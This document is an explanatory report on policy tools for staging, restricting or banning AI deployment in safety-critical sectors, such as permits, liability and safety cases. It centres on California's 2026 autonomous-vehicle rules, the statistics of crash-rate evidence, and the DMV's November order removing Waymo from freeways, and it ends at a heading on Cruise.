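# Policy Instruments for Staging or Restricting AI Deployment in Safety-Critical Sectors

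## What is a premature AI deployment, and what can a policymaker do about it?

Governments can legally slow, narrow or stop the use of AI systems in work where a failure can injure or kill. Their options include permits that expand in stages, outright bans, and rules about who pays after an accident. On November 11, 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, off the state's freeways after several of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone. The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) cites the company's own figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

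A self-driving system can be safe on average and still be unsafe on a particular stretch of road. Regulators therefore usually ask whether a system is safe for a stated job in stated conditions, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that question.

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure could directly cause death, serious injury, or major damage to property or the environment. IEEE, a professional association for engineers, gives roughly this definition in *Safety Critical*. A safety-critical sector is one where such failures can happen, such as road transport, aviation or medicine. Not every system in these sectors is safety-critical. In a hospital, for example, the program that controls an infusion pump is safety-critical, but the software that prints appointment letters is not.

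Deployment means putting a system to ordinary use rather than testing it, and the law sets the boundary between the two. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorized testing program. A driverless car on a test permit therefore does not count as deployed, but it can still injure a pedestrian, so California also controls testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the November order covered both testing and passenger service.

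The operating domain is the set of places, speeds, weather, patients or tasks for which a regulator has approved a system. For vehicles the usual term is "operational design domain", which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to function. A company that wants to deploy must name this domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. It must go back to the DMV before it adds a new type of road or a new area, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. In medicine, a program that reads chest X-rays might be approved only for adults.

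### What "premature" can mean

A deployment is premature when it happens before the system's risks are acceptable, before anyone knows them well enough, or before the people around the system can manage them. These are separate judgments, and a policymaker who confuses them is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

Sometimes the regulator knows that a system is too dangerous. On the roads, an open recall is a clear sign, because it means the manufacturer has a known defect to repair. California's rules allow the DMV to immediately suspend the vehicles that a recall covers, and only those. The freeway order rested on a similar judgment. The DMV told KQED that Waymo's cars had kept entering work zones after corrections for the same fault in May. Collecting more miles does not help in such a case, because the fault is already known. The regulator needs a repair and some demonstration that it works.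 The DMV's test for a permit is whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, and people can disagree about how much risk is unreasonable.

A regulator may also know very little about how dangerous a system is. California prohibited driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until it adopted the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), so these trucks had no driverless safety record on the state's roads. Robotaxi records are a poor guide to the safety of a loaded truck, which needs much more room to stop. When nobody has found a fault to repair, the useful response is to gather evidence while few people are exposed to the risk. California now requires 500,000 test miles with a safety driver in the truck and another 500,000 without one before a company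 can apply to deploy.

Changes to an AI system after approval can leave regulators unsure again how safe it is. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that an earlier version drove.

Other systems work well enough themselves but are deployed before the people and institutions around them are ready. A driverless car may stop correctly for a fire engine and still block the street, with no driver for the crew to ask to move it. Under California's 2026 rules, companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. Governments may also be unready. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that agencies need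 staff who can test an AI system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it. Further testing of the product does not fix these problems. Someone has to train the fire crews or hire the inspectors, often someone other than the developer, so an order that binds only the developer can leave the problem unsolved.

Real decisions mix these judgments. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard" for the freeway order, which its regulations define as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue unrestricted until an investigation is complete. An official who invokes it typically knows there is a fault but not yet how bad it is.

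### Why a firm may deploy too early, or too late

Policymakers may need to intervene because companies' own interests may not lead them to the right launch date, partly because some of the harm falls on people outside the transaction, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the two usual remedies: liability after the event and regulation before it.

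If a firm tests its AI system for one more month, it loses revenue, but the system will injure fewer people. A firm that cares only about profit counts only the injuries it expects to pay for. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, it will stop testing while another month would still be worthwhile for society as a whole.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this argument for AI agents. In its model, each firm chooses how many agents to run and how much to spend on verifying their work. As the cost of unverified risk to the firm approaches zero, its spending on verification falls toward the lowest feasible level. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models security breaches, finds that a firm may deploy more AI than is good for society even if fear of breaches leads it to deploy less than it would in a risk-free world, because others bear part of the loss.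 Rivalry can make this worse, because once competitors adopt a more capable system, a firm may follow them even if it would have done better with the weaker one in a market without rivals. Neither model is about cars or hospitals, so they don't show how far firms' choices there depart from what is good for society, but the same reasoning applies.

Deployment can also benefit people who aren't the firm's customers. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, but pedestrians don't pay Waymo for this safety. A hospital that detects an infectious disease sooner protects people who will never be its patients. A firm that cannot charge for such benefits may launch late or not at all, even where the public would gain.

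A little algebra puts the two effects together. Let *B* be the total benefit of a deployment, *C* the firm's cost of building and running the system, and *H* the total harm. The firm collects a share *b* of the benefit and pays for a share *h* of the harm. It deploys when

*bB* − *C* − *hH* > 0,

whereas deployment is good for everyone together when

*B* − *C* − *H* > 0.

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (1 − *h*)*H* − (1 − *b*)*B*, the harm the firm does not pay for minus the benefit it does not collect. The firm leans toward deploying too soon if this difference is positive and toward waiting too long if it is negative.

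Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show both cases. Suppose the benefit is 100, the cost 50 and the harm 60, and the firm collects 80 of the benefit and pays for 10 of the harm. The firm gains 20 and launches, while society as a whole loses 10. Now suppose the harm is only 10 and the firm pays for all of it, but it can collect only 40 of the benefit. The firm would lose 20, so it stays out, and society forgoes a gain of 40. *H* is often the least known of these numbers before launch.

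### The instruments

The table lists the main instruments. Prabhakar and colleagues caution against treating policy instruments as interchangeable, and the ones listed here differ a good deal in what each party has to know.

| Instrument | When it applies | Who decides | What the decision-maker must know | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Before use, and again at each widening | Regulator, on the developer's application | How the system did in the previous step | Any use inside the current step |
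| Human oversight | During use | Legislature or regulator sets the duty; the person on watch handles each case | Which outputs a person can judge, and in what time | Wide use, provided a person is in place |
| Liability and insurance | After harm, though the prospect of paying is felt earlier | Legislature sets the rule; courts decide claims; insurers set premiums | What happened, who caused it and how large the loss was | Whether, when and how to deploy, once any required cover is in place |
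| Targeted restriction or withdrawal | After approval, when trouble appears | Regulator | Where and when the system fails, or why no part of the permission can stand | Other places and uses after a restriction; other firms' systems after a withdrawal |
| Moratorium or ban | Usually before use | Legislature, or a regulator with the power | Why no form of the use is acceptable for now | Whatever lies outside the prohibition, often including research |

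A staged rollout widens permission to deploy a system in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. That evidence may include a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An early step can be a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of limited length and scale in which the regulator relaxes or adapts some of the ordinary rules.

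Human oversight rules require that a person approve, monitor or be able to stop what an AI system does. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to make such oversight possible. Research on human oversight often focuses on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

Liability rules come in two basic forms. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it caused only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays either way. A firm that could not pay for all the harm it may cause is "judgment-proof", and the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters it. Compulsory insurance is one answer. The California DMV will not grant a deployment permit until the manufacturer shows that it can pay damages, through insurance, a surety bond (another company's promise to pay if the manufacturer does not) or proof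 that it can pay them itself. An insurer that covers the manufacturer has its own reason to examine the risk, but mainly the part its client is liable for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) states that the scope of liability determines how far insurers can regulate.

A targeted restriction removes part of a permission, while a withdrawal removes all of it. California's DMV can reduce a company's fleet, operating domain or hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. Requiring a person in the car is also a form of human oversight, so the rows of the table overlap in practice. A moratorium is a prohibition that is meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met, while a ban has no planned end.

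Preemption can take a decision away from the body listed in the column on who decides. Under this legal doctrine, a higher-level law may displace a state's law, and a higher-level law or a regulator's approval may block claims for damages.

### Timing and scope

Ex ante instruments, such as permits, apply before a system enters use. Ex post instruments, such as lawsuits, apply after it has entered use or caused harm. The incidents behind the freeway order had injured nobody, but the order was still ex post because Waymo was already carrying passengers on freeways. Compulsory insurance has elements of both, because the firm arranges cover beforehand and the insurer pays afterwards.

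Scholars disagree about how much to rely on rules set before deployment and how much on remedies after harm. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) sets out the case for acting beforehand, drawing on the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who argue that early rules can shape a system's design and prevent harm that a court could only compensate. By contrast, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) stresses that the law also needs ways to respond after harm has happened, because some harms emerge only once an adaptive system is in real-world use, and no list of risks drawn up in advance will contain them all.

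An official who acts before harm occurs has to forecast what will go wrong, while a court that acts afterwards has to reconstruct what did, which can be hard when several parties contributed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an AI agent that repeatedly places a harmful order. The vendor's web page, the model and a slow review process all contributed, and nobody can divide up the blame without a record that links each decision to each action.

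A policymaker also has to decide how much to restrict, and can restrict a system, a use or a place. Cruise, another robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. This restricted its system throughout the state. A restriction on a use applies to anyone who would engage in it. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits certain practices regardless of the software used. The freeway order restricted a place. In a hospital, the equivalent options might be to withdraw an image-reading program, forbid staff to rely on it without a doctor's review, or confine it to one clinic.

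Which of these fits depends on what the regulator believes is wrong. Cars that mishandle freeway construction zones can keep operating on residential streets if the regulator thinks the fault is confined to freeways. Keeping cars off one type of road does not address the problem if the company has misrepresented safety information. In California, such misrepresentation is one of the grounds on which the DMV may immediately suspend the whole permit.

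## How much evidence shows that a system is ready?

The simplest evidence that a system is safe is a long record of use in which nobody gets hurt. The rarer the harm, the longer the record must be, and for road deaths it must cover hundreds of millions of miles.

### Counting harm that rarely happens

Suppose a system has completed *n* trials without an accident. A trial might be a mile, a flight or a patient. If the chance of an accident in each trial is *p*, and one trial does not affect the next, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

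(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p* when *p* is small. For example, if a triage program has sorted 3,000 emergency patients without a fatal mistake, its true rate of fatal mistakes could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Kalra noted in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could do it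 in six weeks, but a fleet of that size is already a large deployment.

The 275 million miles are a minimum. One death during the test, whoever caused it, raises the requirement to about 435 million. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers can take far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles.

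*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of billions of miles rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure is unaffected because it comes from an exact formula, but the objection matters for cars that are much safer than human drivers. For a death rate 80% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock's approximation gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. A large fleet could therefore prove a big improvement in the death rate, though proving a small one takes billions of miles.

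### What 50,000 miles can show

Suppose a regulator requires 50,000 test miles before it grants a permit. If the cars complete them without a crash, the upper bound on their crash rate is 3/50,000, or 60 crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts the human rate at 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. A perfect test record would therefore be compatible with cars that crash about 15 times as often as people do.

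A test this short depends heavily on luck. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would finish it without such a crash about 82% of the time, and cars five times as dangerous would do so 36% of the time. California asks driverless trucks for 500,000 miles at each testing stage, which lowers the bound to 6 per million miles.

A short test can still catch a system that is far from ready. A 50,000-mile test will probably reveal any fault that occurs more often than about once in 17,000 miles. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a 50,000-mile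 test would produce about 150 crashes. A regulator can also learn from the times when test drivers have to take over, even if there is no collision.

### Waymo's record

In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, wrote that only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous statistical analysis of its safety. US regulators require operators to report crashes but not miles driven, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without both.

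Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Besides the 82% reduction in injury crashes, it reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Both comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

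The same arithmetic of rare events applies to each city's results. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over Waymo's mileage, so luck is a poor explanation for Waymo having none. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

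### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They leave out freeways and count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with crashed Waymo cars per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it should.

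Waymo's comparison also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary by city.

Comparisons with human drivers also need to account for place and time, because robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts late at night, where people crash more. Waymo's published figures already adjust for place. In Waymo's newest benchmark paper, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also adjusted for hour and day, using traffic counts from the data company Inrix. They found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to five times the average on weekdays and higher still on weekends. People who drove in the same places at the same hours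 as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as drivers overall. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this matched benchmark and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Without any adjustment for place or time, the reduction in injury crashes would still be around 70%.

Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Over 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, they found 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgments are subjective and the mileage still comes from Waymo, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the company's own method.

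The two analyses agree much less about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the rates in Teoh and colleagues' study imply about 76% fewer. Most of the gap comes from the crash rates for human drivers, which are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' study. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without a correction. They found only 35% fewer crashes in the city for all severities combined, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The human crash rates in these comparisons seem less reliable than the Waymo rates.

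Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

Empty cars probably explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' sample, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by a similar 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

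### What the average leaves out

Bryan Reimer objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which challenges the 3/*n* rule's assumption that every mile is a trial of the same system. Waymo responds that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to compare, and that recent miles make up most of the total.

How quickly crash data can reveal that a new version of a system is less safe depends on the type of harm. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that its fleet had driven a little over 220 million miles by the end of March. The fleet now drives nearly 4 million miles a week. By the company's own benchmark, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in a week's mileage, while Waymo's cars average fewer than 3. If a new version lost most of that advantage, the increase in injury crashes would be detectable within weeks. For deaths, even three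 months without a fatality would leave an upper bound of about 6 per 100 million miles, five times the 2024 US rate of 1.20.

Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but they based that figure on a national death rate, and local rates differ widely. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average is three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need 8.4 times as many miles without a fatal crash in Boston as in Memphis to show that its fatal crash rate is no higher than that of local human drivers.

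An average can also hide a serious fault in an unusual setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars drive one mile in 10,000 past roadworks and cause injury crashes there at 20 times the average human rate. Over Waymo's whole record, that would add about two crashes to some 180, too few to notice in the total.

The fault behind California's freeway restriction was even harder to see in these figures. The cars that entered the closed construction zone did not hit anything, Waymo told Sataua, so there was no crash to count. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall, so its percentages are not evidence about freeways or winter roads. They also exclude any crash that a Waymo helped cause without being hit itself, because police data on human drivers exclude such vehicles too.

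Evidence is also lacking for other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that studies of crash rates can cover only the operators that publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to places where Waymo has not yet deployed.

### Safer than whom?

All these percentages compare Waymo with actual human drivers, including drunk, distracted and tired ones. Waymo defends this as the way to measure how its cars affect current road safety. Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison but note that it differs from a comparison with how well a person could drive, and that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a deployment safe.

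A sober driver is a harder standard to meet. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. Removing those crashes from the human record without changing the mileage would lower the death rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet would need to drive about 470 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. This probably overstates the difference, since sober drivers also die in crashes that drunk drivers cause. Waymo compares its system with an unimpaired, attentive driver, but only in its collision-avoidance work. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

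When Swiss Re compared Waymo only with recent models, which have better safety equipment, it found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims, only slightly smaller reductions than in the original comparison.

The right comparison depends partly on what the system replaces. A robotaxi passenger might otherwise have driven home drunk or taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxis. In medicine, the same program might replace a specialist at one hospital but nobody at a clinic without one. If the program falls short of the best available care, it could be premature at the hospital and still be a clear improvement at the clinic.

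Some critics want automated vehicles to be safer than any human driver. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are going to expand. Kalra had a different worry, that if the average driver is the standard, manufacturers may make their cars only as safe as the rule requires. A stricter standard takes longer to meet, however, and people keep driving in the meantime.

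### When counting is impossible

A new system has no operating record, so its developer usually presents a safety case instead. The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo's engineers group the possible hazards, set a standard for each group, and check test results against those standards before release. Before launch, an inspector can't verify that a car will kill fewer people than human drivers do, but can verify that it detects a pedestrian at a given distance in the dark and ask why that distance is enough. A safety case can also explain why evidence from an older version still applies to a new one, which partly answers Reimer.

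A safety case is only as good as its list of hazards and the evidence for each, and the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was already safe.

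A safety case can also rely on a repair that doesn't work. Waymo's May corrections for construction zones didn't work, perhaps because the company's tests of them were too easy or because the November closure differed from anything in those tests. Either way, a regulator needs the means to test a safety case's claims as well as follow its argument.

Simulation supplies much of the evidence in a safety case, because engineers can run a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused these crashes, and a driverless car may fail in ways that don't appear in human crash records. Liu and colleagues' tests,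 which an outside team designed, found several previously unknown unsafe situations. A simulation can show that a system fails in a given situation, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often that situation arises on real roads.

Near misses are real events and far more common than crashes. If there were 100 for every crash, a fleet would need only a hundredth of the miles to record as many near misses as crashes. But it is hard to estimate the crash rate from near misses, because the ratio may depend on who or what is driving. For the same kind of near miss, there might be one crash per 100 with a human driver, one per 1,000 with a computer that brakes faster, or one per 10 with a computer that has misunderstood the scene. A regulator can act on near misses without knowing the ratio if they all point to the same fault, as the entries into construction zones did.

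Kalra and Paddock doubted that even these methods could show, before public use, whether a system was ready. They recommended pilot studies as an intermediate step, under rules that regulators would revise on a schedule as results came in.

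## How does staged rollout work on public roads?

California lets companies gather their evidence on public roads in three steps. They test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. The California DMV adopted the current rules on April 28, 2026. The table shows what a company must do before each step.

| Step | Who is in the driver's seat | What a light vehicle needs first | What a heavy truck needs first | How long the permit lasts |
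|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained test driver | Trials under controlled conditions | Trials under controlled conditions | Two years |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver | Two years |
| Commercial deployment | Nobody | Another 50,000 miles, driverless | Another 500,000 miles, driverless | Until the company gives it up or the DMV suspends or revokes it |

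The test miles must cover the whole operating domain that the company wants, so a company that plans to serve steep, foggy streets must drive some of its miles on them. The public may ride in the test vehicles, but only for free. Truck companies may do much of their testing outside California if they give the state the same reports about it. Of the million miles a truck needs, only 200,000 must be in the state, according to the law firm Covington.

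The rules also limit which roads driverless trucks may use and what they may carry. They must stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between depots or similar sites. They may not carry household goods, oversize loads or bulk liquids. The ban on bulk liquids keeps fuel tankers out of the early stages, because a single bad tanker crash could be a disaster.

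### The safety case and the decision

Test mileage on this scale can expose only gross faults, so a lot depends on the safety case. At every step, companies must submit a description of it that covers 14 areas. Some concern the driving itself, such as the operating domain and testing, and others concern the organization around the car, including maintenance, cybersecurity, crash investigation and the training of remote staff. For driverless vehicles, California DMV rules require the company to state the average and maximum delay on the link between the car and the remote assistant, and to explain how it tested that its operations can cope with the delay.

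This requires much more of companies than federal policy does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has encouraged voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade. According to Covington, companies have tended to respond with high-level narratives. NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them. California's DMV intends to evaluate the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts. Some commenters objected that the state's requirements went beyond the industry's usual definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection.

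An application to deploy must also include crash reports and records of hard braking from the previous 12 months. For driverless systems, the company must also report every case in which a car got stuck in a traffic lane and somebody had to retrieve it or drive it away. The DMV then decides whether the testing shows that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that phrase, as Covington points out, so the DMV has wide discretion even over a company that has met every numerical requirement.

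A robotaxi company that charges for rides also needs a separate license from the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees Uber and Lyft too. The 2026 rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. The company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, at what hours and from what date, but the DMV's rules don't require their consent.

### Widening a permit

After deployment begins, a company has to apply again for any of seven kinds of change: using new road types, entering new areas, greatly increasing top speed, changing the level of automation, introducing a new vehicle model, changing the days or hours of service, or removing a restriction listed in the permit, such as one on heavy rain. Each application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 new test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks.

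The fee is only $3,275, so the main burden is testing and delay. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would finish the 25,000 miles in about two weeks. Ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would need 50 days to finish theirs.

The California DMV rules don't require a company to apply before updating its software, even to replace the program that drives its cars, although it must apply to start service an hour earlier. Leaving updates out makes sense, because if every one needed 25,000 test miles, a company that found a dangerous fault would have to delay the repair. But it also means that the DMV's approval of one version carries over to the next based largely on the company's own checks. Bryan Reimer's objection to old mileage therefore applies to old approvals as well.

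The fresh miles are also unlikely to reveal rare faults. Suppose a system drives into a closed work zone once every 500,000 freeway miles (an invented rate). A test of 25,000 miles would have about a 5% chance of revealing the problem. If the test missed it, a company with a large fleet would discover it in commercial service, so the DMV also needs ways to reverse a step.

### Stepping back

Instead of suspending a company, the DMV can limit its fleet, hours or operating domain, including speed and weather, or require a person in the car. Companies report their mileage to the DMV every quarter, which federal crash reports don't include.

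Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice serves as evidence, and the DMV can follow it with a demand for video and sensor data. The section of the rules that creates the notice sets no fine.

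Emergency officials can act even faster by sending electronic messages to clear driverless cars from an area. The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes, but a car caught in traffic may take longer to leave. The rules define an emergency as sudden and unexpected, so these messages are better suited to a building fire than to a planned construction closure.

Suspension and revocation are for more serious cases. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once on several grounds, including an imminent hazard. A company under an immediate order can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The order stays in force in the meantime.

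On paper, getting a restriction lifted is easier than widening a permit. To add freeways to its permit, a company must drive 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. If a restriction has barred it from freeways, it can ask to return by submitting data that describe how it fixed the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction if the data satisfy it. The rules set no minimum mileage for this and require no independent test, although the DMV can ask for more before it is satisfied.

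### Waymo on the freeway

In November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. California imposed a first restriction, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

In June, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA to correct the software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The cars began gradually returning to freeways in late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

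On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars spread across the lanes to slow everyone behind them, usually because of a hazard ahead. The Waymo tried to pass them. Potter writes that video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

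The DMV's order of November 11 removed freeways from both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. A spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said the cars posed an imminent hazard because they kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no authority in other states, so the pause in Arizona, Florida and Texas was voluntary.

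The public learned of the order on November 17, six days after it took effect. California's rules require a company to notify the owners of affected vehicles, so the required notice does not reach the public when the company owns the fleet.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they may encounter there. Potter reports that the DMV has not set a date for a decision.

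### Was the narrow restriction the right one?

The order did not affect Waymo's service on surface streets, which carries more than half a million trips a week. The main drawback for riders is longer trips on routes that would have used a freeway, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Such a limited measure is easier to justify early. A full suspension would have been hard to defend, given Waymo's injury record on surface streets.

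The restriction also returned Waymo to the first stage of rollout without stopping its work. Sataua reports that the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This lets it collect evidence on the kind of road where the fault appeared, with someone ready to brake.

The fault may not be specific to freeways. Surface streets also have cones, closed lanes and police officers, so a car that misreads a closure on Route 101 may also misread one downtown. Even then, the restriction would make sense, because a car at 65 miles per hour carries nearly seven times as much energy as it does at 25 and has less time to correct a mistake. But the DMV would have reduced the danger without removing its cause, so it would also need to watch how Waymo's cars behave around roadworks in the city.

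MyNewsLA reports that Waymo resumed freeway service in July after saying it had made software updates and other improvements. Press accounts of the return describe the company's assurances but no test that the DMV set. About 14 weeks later, Waymo's cars drove into a closure again.

A rough calculation suggests how much evidence a regulator might want. Suppose there were exactly 12 incursions before the May pause, spread evenly over about six months of freeway service. A repaired fleet of the same size would then need about seven weeks without an incursion before a regulator could use the 3/*n* rule to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. But three cars entered the same closure on November 5, so incursions may come in clusters. If the 12 took place at only four separate closures, the fleet would need about 20 weeks. Waymo's cars could have run without an incursion from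 late July until early November and still not have reached that threshold.

Seeking out roadworks would test a repair faster than waiting for closures to turn up by chance. Test drivers could drive through many closures in a few weeks, with different layouts, lighting and equipment. The DMV could choose some of the closures without telling the company in advance. An ordinary mileage requirement would be a poor substitute, since most freeway miles contain no closure.

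### Cruise and the problem of trust

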